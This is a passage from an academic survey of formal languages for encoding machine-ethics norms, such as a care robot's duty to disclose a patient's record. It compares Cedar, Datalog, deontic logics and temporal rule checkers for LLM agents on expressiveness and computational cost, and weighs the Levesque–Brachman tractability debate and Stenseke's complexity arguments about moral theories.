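Part (c) requires the robot to act within 24 hours of a leak. Cedar runs only when the robot requests an action, and it returns "allow" or "deny", so if the robot does nothing, Cedar has no request to evaluate. The policy can permit the robot to tell Ana but cannot require it to. A SHACL validator could at least report the missing message, because it checks stored data rather than requests.

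A designer can approximate the duty by forbidding every other action. Suppose the surrounding software keeps a list of leaks and passes "hours since the oldest unreported leak" with each request. Once this number exceeds 24, a rule can forbid every action except telling Ana. But the robot could obey this rule by doing nothing. The rule would also stop the robot from calling the emergency team unless the designer added more exceptions.

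Fuchs (2025) points out in *Policy as Code, Policy as Type* that any computation Cedar can't express has to move into the program that calls it. In one of his examples, a company officer may transfer money at most five times a day. Cedar can compare the number of transfers with five, but another program has to count them and may count them incorrectly.

Datalog can go slightly further with part (c), because a rule can derive MustTell(robot, ana) from the fact of a leak, which represents a contrary-to-duty obligation. But Palumbo and colleagues' program reads only Allow and Deny when deciding on an action, so the derived duty has no effect unless another program acts on it.

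Part (d) depends on what the robot knows and what Ana believes, and neither language has operators for knowledge or belief. Palumbo and colleagues let rules call outside functions, including classifiers, so a designer could connect a classifier that labels messages as misleading. The classifier's label would then replace a definition of "misleading", and Datalog would only combine that label with other facts. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, note that Cedar can deny tool calls but not behaviour that consists only of dialogue. If the robot misleads Ana in conversation without calling a tool, Cedar again has nothing to evaluate.

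### Rules about the order of actions

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for temporal rules that provides some of what part (c) needs. Its predicates, such as Before, After, Forall and Exists, apply to the list of tool calls so far. One rule lets an agent look up an order only if it has already identified the customer by email and the customer owns the order. When the agent proposes a call, a program translates the rules and the list into first-order logic and uses an SMT solver to check whether adding the call would break a rule. If it would, the language model has to generate a different call.

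A rule of this kind can require the robot to tell Ana about a leak before it makes any other call. This comes closer to a duty than the Cedar version, because the program keeps steering the robot towards a permitted call. The language can also query stored data, so a designer could add a clock and delay the restriction for 24 hours. But the check runs only when the robot proposes a call, so it can't make an idle robot act. A simple requirement that a message follow each leak would also be violated just after the leak, before the robot could send the message, because the list of calls has to satisfy every rule at every step.

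On a customer-service benchmark, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% is expected because the program rejects any call that breaks a rule, so the increase in completed tasks is more informative. Task completion rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

### From written instructions to Cedar

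People usually write an agent's instructions in English, so someone has to translate them into formal rules. Mondl and colleagues automated the translation for an agent that works with medical records. Earlier researchers had written a policy of 88 rules for it and coded 23 of them by hand. In their system, one language model writes Cedar rules, Cedar's tools check them for errors and contradictions, and another language model judges whether they match the English.

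Mondl and colleagues report that the translated rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded rules, but they give no count. When they replayed recorded runs of the agent on ordinary tasks, the translated rules would have blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. This doesn't show that the translation is accurate, because overly strict rules would also block most runs. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before changing a record. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own, so the agent may have had no reason to do either.

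In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 test cases, each with an English requirement and a correct Cedar policy. They used the solver to check whether each generated policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one. The language model GPT-6-Luna got 132 policies right (66%) when it wrote them directly from the English, and 178 (89%) with the AUTOCEDAR method.

The method sets bounds on the policy before the model writes it. The model translates each sentence into a small condition, which a person or another language model approves or rejects. The program combines the approved conditions into "floors", which contain requests the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow. If a draft policy fails, the solver usually finds a specific request that the draft handles wrongly, and the model tries again.

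A second test used 316 access requests based on requirements documents for healthcare, course registration and conference management. This time the model also had to choose the vocabulary, meaning the types and attributes that can appear in rules.

| Method | Requests the vocabulary could express | Of these, decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 253 | 109 (43%) |
| AUTOCEDAR | 270 | 268 (99%) |

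Most of the difference comes from the healthcare documents, where direct translation decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly. Its vocabulary for these documents used generic resources and broad actions, so it could express more requests than AUTOCEDAR's but fewer of the distinctions that mattered.

Vatsa and colleagues illustrate the problem with an app in which band members may download their album. If the vocabulary contains only the role "band member", members of any band can download the album. The rule needs a link from each album to its band. A solver can't detect this mistake, because it compares formulas that all use the same vocabulary.

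It also cannot detect a wrong target. In the 200 test cases, AUTOCEDAR produced 19 finished policies that differed from the correct ones, and all 19 had passed every check against their own targets. In 17 of them, the target required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denies. The test conditions were also favourable, because a language model had written the English requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than most real documents.

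## What the restricted systems lose and what they keep

Cedar applies parts (a) and (b) of the disclosure norm to every patient and always returns an answer, but it cannot make a silent robot tell Ana about a leak. The other logics also have gaps or need a lot of computation. The table below compares them on the four parts of the norm, on either-or duties (such as notifying the physician or the family), and on agency (who brought something about).

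"Yes" means the language expresses the feature directly or lets its user define an operator for it. "Copies" means the rule needs grounding. "By hand" means somebody has to add and maintain atoms, conditions or special cases.

| Logic | (a) Everyone | (b) Exception | (c) Duty after a breach | (c) Deadline | (d) Knowledge and belief | Either-or duty | Agency | Task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
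| Higher-order logic (LogiKEy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Find a proof | Semi-decidable |
| Deontic cognitive event calculus | Yes | By hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Find a proof | Semi-decidable |
| STIT for individual agents | Copies | By hand | By hand | By hand | By hand | Yes | Yes | Test satisfiability | NP-complete for one agent, NEXPTIME-complete for more |
| Temporal logic with time limits | Copies | By hand | By hand | Yes | By hand | Yes | By hand | Check a finite log, or test satisfiability | Polynomial time for a log, EXPSPACE-complete for satisfiability |
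| Planning language | Copies | By hand | By hand | By hand | By hand | By hand | Partly | Check a given plan | Polynomial time to PSPACE-complete, depending on the principle |
| Input/output logic | Copies | By hand | Yes | By hand | By hand | Yes | By hand | Derive an obligation | co-NP-complete, or second level of the polynomial hierarchy if it handles breaches |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Copies | Yes | Yes | By hand | By hand | By hand | By hand | Derive all conclusions | Linear time |
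| Answer set programming | Copies | Yes | By hand | By hand | By hand | Yes | By hand | Find a stable model | NP-complete |
| Propositional Horn clauses | Copies | By hand | By hand | By hand | By hand | No | By hand | Derive all conclusions | Linear time |
| Datalog | Yes | Yes | By hand | By hand | By hand | By hand | By hand | Derive all conclusions | Polynomial time in the data |
| Cedar | Yes | Yes | No | No | By hand | No | By hand | Check one request | Polynomial time |

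The two "Partly" entries are for logics with a limited notion of agency. The event calculus records which agent performed which action, and the planning language tests what an action caused, but neither has an operator to express what an agent guarantees.

Reasoning about the features specific to norms can take little computation. Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions and duties that arise after a breach in linear time. General features of logic, which are used in every subject, can require much more. An "or" can force a program to try case after case, and a search for a proof about everyone may never stop. Datalog and Cedar avoid endless searches by applying their rules only to the individuals in a database or a request.

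A designer can't estimate the computational complexity of a combined logic by adding up the complexities of its parts. Satisfiability in S5, a logic of knowledge, goes from NP-complete with one agent to PSPACE-complete with two, even though the second agent adds no new kind of operator.

### Three kinds of loss

When designers restate a norm in a more restricted language, they may make it longer, lose some of its content, or move a judgement outside the logic.

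The vegan Pac-Man loses only brevity, as long as its list of individuals is complete. Without variables, its range rules would run to thousands of copies, but they would forbid exactly the same moves as a few rules with variables. The copies take more memory and are much harder for a person to review, but a program can generate them when it needs them.

Horn clauses cannot fully express the duty to notify the physician or the family. A restricted language can express a norm if one of its formulas, however long, is true in exactly the situations that the norm allows. No set of Horn clauses over the two notifications meets this condition, because any set that allows notifying only the physician and also allows notifying only the family must allow notifying neither, which the duty forbids.

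Designers often repair such a loss by adding a new atom, here "somebody responsible knows". Two Horn clauses can derive it, one from each notification, and a third can require it to be true. But the clauses still allow the atom to be true when nobody has notified anyone, so something outside the rules has to ensure that it is true only when a notification has been made.

The planning language is a clear example of this relocation. A program can check a plan against the deontological principle in polynomial time because a utility function has already marked each action as good, bad or neutral. Lindner and colleagues leave these values to the modeller and deliberately don't require them to be consistent, so an action can count as neutral even if all its effects are bad. If the modeller marks pushing a man off a bridge as neutral, the push passes the deontological check. The theorem about polynomial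 time covers only reading the marks, not the moral judgement needed to assign them.

Relocating a question to the input can be the right choice. Ana and her nurse should determine whether she has consented, and the robot can rely on a signed form. Relocation is a worse choice when the norm was supposed to settle the question. If a sedated patient nods, someone has to decide whether that counts as consent, and a field called "consented" records the decision but not the reasons for it.

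Some designers would give such judgements to a classifier. Learning theory provides a rough estimate of how many examples this takes. Suppose that a program chooses among N candidate rules, that one of them is correct, and that its training examples are a random sample of the cases it will meet later. If it picks a rule that fits all the examples, then

(1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

examples are enough to keep the error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates and both ε and δ set to 5%, about 340 examples are enough. That is affordable, but a robot that sends 1,000 messages a week could still misjudge nearly 50 of them. The formula also takes for granted that the examples have correct labels. Stenseke, who uses this formula in his survey, concludes that the main difficulty for moral machine learning is justifying the assumptions that people build in, more than the amount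 of computation. For part (d), whoever labels the training messages decides what "misleading" means.

### Four ways to contain the cost

The most obvious way to limit computation is to restrict the language. Defeasible deontic logic has no "or" in its rules, and Cedar has no loops. The limit then holds for every input, but some content takes longer to express or can't be expressed at all.

Designers can also keep the language but check a single model instead of testing validity. Testing whether a STIT formula is valid requires considering every model, while Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's program examines one model of one car. SHACL validators and log monitors similarly check only the data they are given. The results are reliable for that model or data but don't show what would happen elsewhere.

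LogiKEy and ShadowProver instead use incomplete theorem proving. They keep nearly all the expressiveness, but some questions get no answer before the time limit. The designer then has to make a moral decision about what the system should do by default.

A program can do the reasoning before deployment. Neufeld's agents look up the number of violations in a table that a prover filled in beforehand, and AWS's tools compare Cedar policies before anyone uses them. Slow reasoning does little harm at that stage, but someone has to rebuild the table or repeat the comparison whenever the rules change.

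These methods combine well; Neufeld's agents, for example, use both a restricted language and a table. The methods also differ in when a failure is discovered. An author who tries to write an either-or duty in Horn clauses finds out while writing that she can't, whereas an incomplete prover may run out of time when the system is already in use. Restriction loses this advantage if the author settles for an approximation without noticing, as when PolicyKG turned "pay before each semester" into "pay".

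### The dispute over restricted languages

Researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that studies how to store information so that programs can reason with it, argued about restricting logics long before machine ethics researchers did. In the mid-1980s, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman described a trade-off between expressiveness and tractability.

Two small languages for defining classes show how one added construct can make reasoning much harder. The smaller language can define "records all of whose readers are nurses". The larger one adds a construct that narrows a relation, so it can also define "records all of whose *adult* readers are nurses". A program can decide in polynomial time whether one class must contain another in the smaller language, but the same problem is co-NP-hard in the larger one. Without the proof, someone adding the construct would have no reason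 to expect such an increase in difficulty.

Levesque and Brachman also argued that expressive power matters mainly because it lets people leave things unsaid. A simple database has to record who consented, but a logic with "or" can record that Ana or her guardian consented without specifying which. The program then has to reason about both possibilities, and ten independent entries like this give it 1,024 combinations to consider.

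They concluded that a general-purpose system should offer a restricted language and give correct answers within a predictable time. Other programs, such as the one controlling a care robot, depend on those answers and can't do their work if one never arrives.

In 1991 Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil replied that these restrictions make a system too weak to count as general-purpose. Users still need the definitions that the language excludes, so they put them elsewhere, perhaps in the surrounding program or in names that people can interpret but the system cannot. The guarantee of speed and correctness then covers only what remains in the system. Doyle and Patil recommended a fully expressive language. They wanted people to judge a system by its overall usefulness, including how much a late or imperfect answer matters, and not only by soundness, completeness and worst-case time.

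Two examples from machine ethics support their diagnosis. Cedar can't count a company officer's transfers, so another program counts them. The restraining bolts need an outside clock to track their deadlines. In both cases, a mistake in the outside program can make a correct rule produce a wrong verdict.

Their remedy, a more expressive language, is less convincing because people writing the rules can still leave judgements outside them. DAPRECO, for example, uses first-order statements but represents "without undue delay" with a property called "nonDelayed" that none of its rules define. A more expressive language also leaves open what the robot should do when the prover runs out of time.

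The two positions fit different stages of the work. A hospital could write its norm in an expressive language and then derive a restricted version for the robot to use. The hospital would then have a record of what the robot's version omits. Kautz and Selman's pairs of Horn theories are a small-scale example, since they show which questions the restricted versions can't settle.

### Worst cases and typical cases

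Another objection to Levesque and Brachman is that worst-case results predict little about typical inputs. A proof that a problem is NP-complete shows that some inputs are probably hard, but not that a hospital will ever encounter one.

Levesque himself contributed evidence for this in 1992, when he, David Mitchell and Bart Selman generated random 3SAT formulas and measured how long a standard solver took. The hard formulas clustered around 4.3 clauses per atom. Formulas with far fewer clauses usually had many solutions, so the solver soon found one, and with far more clauses it soon ran into contradictions. In 1998 Ian Horrocks reported that his program FaCT could sort a large medical terminology into classes and subclasses, even though reasoning in its logic takes exponential time in the worst case.

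Limiting a model's structure can also make a hard problem easy. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables affect the probabilities of which others. Calculating an exact probability from one is NP-hard in general. But if the variables form a simple chain, the time grows only in proportion to n × v², where n is the number of variables and v is the number of values each can take. For a chain of 20 yes-or-no variables, this takes about 80 steps, while listing every combination of values would take over a million.

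A polynomial bound doesn't guarantee a fast answer. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable but is too slow to use even when n is 2.

So complexity classes are a poor guide to how long a robot will take on typical inputs. But nobody in machine ethics has good data on what typical inputs look like. The trolley simulations were tiny, while a robot on a ward may have to reason about thousands of facts. Some requests may also be designed to slow the prover down. If a robot permits an action whenever its prover times out, someone who wants Ana's record has a reason to construct such a request. A worst-case guarantee on running time protects against this in a way that a good average doesn't.

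### Can tractability rule out a moral theory?

Stenseke applies complexity theory to moral theories themselves. He argues that a machine can follow a theory only if it can solve the problems the theory poses. Many of those problems are intractable or undecidable, so tractability limits which theories a machine could follow. His "Moral Tractability Thesis" extends this argument to people. If human moral thinking must also be tractable, complexity limits what a moral theory can reasonably require of anyone.

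The analysis starts with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes. It assumes the machine has an oracle that gives the value of any outcome in a single step, so choosing the best of n actions takes only n queries. But actions can be combined, and the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts. For example, two medicines that each help a patient can harm her when taken together. With n actions there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 sequences if order matters, and ten actions give 1,023 combinations or nearly ten million sequences. A real machine has no oracle, so it also has to predict the outcomes.

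A machine can follow the stored rule "in situation X, do Y" with a single look-up. Stenseke points out that this presupposes that the machine can recognise X and that somebody has established that Y is right in every instance of X. Both require judgement, so following rules looks much easier only because that judgement is made before the look-up.

His analysis of the Golden Rule supports a similar conclusion. Suppose a robot tests each of 20 possible actions against ten preferences of its own, which takes 200 checks. Using ten preferences from each of 50 patients instead takes 10,000 checks, which is still trivial for a computer. But the robot now needs information about what every patient wants, and a lack of that information will limit it long before computing time does.

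Some of the limits Stenseke describes are absolute. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can always determine whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever disclose a record without consent. A hospital can avoid this problem by accepting only robots built so that every disclosure must pass a permission check, which applies the restricted-language strategy to whole programs.

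Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible depends heavily on the word "perfect". He mainly studies exact solutions, partly because anyone who accepts an approximation has to explain how close it must be. That is a fair demand, but many moral theories don't require the best possible act. For example, the doctrine of double effect, as Lindner and colleagues encode it, sets five conditions, none of which requires the plan to have the best available outcome.

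Many philosophers distinguish what makes an act right from how an agent should decide. A utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome and still advise people and robots to decide by simple rules. Intractability therefore counts against using even a theory that requires the best act to make decisions, but it does not refute the theory's account of rightness. Stenseke himself suggests that consequentialism may work better as an ideal than as a way to make decisions.

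### One theory, several problems

If complexity could rule out moral theories, researchers should be able to agree on how complex each one is. In an early attempt to measure this, Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined a condition that an action has to satisfy under each of hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, and analysed how long it takes to meet each condition. He found that hedonism was the least complex and that the other two theories were in equivalent classes. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, by Stenseke and Balkenius, reports that Reynolds found both need exponential time in the worst case.

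The plan-permissibility theorems place deontology in polynomial time and show that utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete, whereas Reynolds grouped the two theories together. Stenseke and Balkenius call these results conflicting. The results are compatible for utilitarianism, because every known algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. They do conflict for deontology, which takes exponential time according to Reynolds but only a single pass through the plan according to the theorems.

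Both results can be correct, because they answer different questions. Lindner and colleagues' program receives a finished plan whose actions already have moral values. Small changes to this task make a large difference to its complexity, even though the theory stays the same:

- Does this plan contain a bad action? A program can find out in linear time.
- Is there any plan that reaches the goal without a bad action? This is PSPACE-complete. If none of the available actions is bad, it is simply the question of whether a plan exists, which is already that hard.
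- Does a general rule, written in first-order logic, forbid this action? This is only semi-decidable.

The amount of computation utilitarianism requires varies just as much. Given a list of outcomes and their utilities, a program can find the best outcome by reading the list once. A utilitarian robot with such a list would decide faster than a deontological robot that had to find its own plan.

Stenseke's thesis should therefore be narrowed to say that tractability constrains a theory combined with a task and a way of describing the facts. He accepts much of this, and warns that comparing the complexity of deontology and consequentialism may mislead because the result depends on what one takes each theory to require. A designer who picks deontology because it supposedly needs less computation has probably assumed that someone else will supply the labels.

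### A rule as a stored answer

Stenseke and Balkenius also compared three algorithms in a small 2022 simulation. It had ten situations, each with a set of possible actions. Each action had a random value between −40 and +40, which the agent could learn only by trying the action. They measured how much computation each algorithm used by counting its steps.

The first algorithm tries every action in a situation and records the values, then compares them all whenever the situation recurs and chooses the best action. The second takes any action already recorded as having a positive value. The third works like the first, but once it has found the best action, it stores a rule to take that action in that situation and skips the comparison in future.

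Over 300 decisions, the first and third algorithms both reached the best available values, and the third took a twentieth as many steps as the first. The second was also much faster than the first, but it chose actions that were only good enough. All three began to converge on their final averages after about 100 decisions.

Stenseke and Balkenius present the third algorithm as a hybrid of consequentialism and deontology, and take its result to show how rules can reduce the computation needed to work out consequences. The algorithm does save computation, but it does so by storing an answer, and a program could do the same with the verdicts of any theory. Neufeld's table of violations saves time in the same way. The experiment also doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right rule in a realistic setting, because the simulation supplies the values and repeats the same ten situations unchanged.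 Stenseke and Balkenius acknowledge that real environments are far more complex, and that for a trained system the computation needed for the ethical decision itself may be insignificant compared with that needed for training.

A care robot couldn't learn this way in any case, since it would have to leak Ana's record to discover that leaking is bad. A stored rule's reliability also depends on how the situation it applies to is described. Suppose the robot has learned to send Ana's record to her sister on request, and Ana then withdraws her consent. If the description includes consent, the robot is in a new situation and the old rule no longer applies. If it doesn't, the robot finds the old rule in a single step and sends the record.
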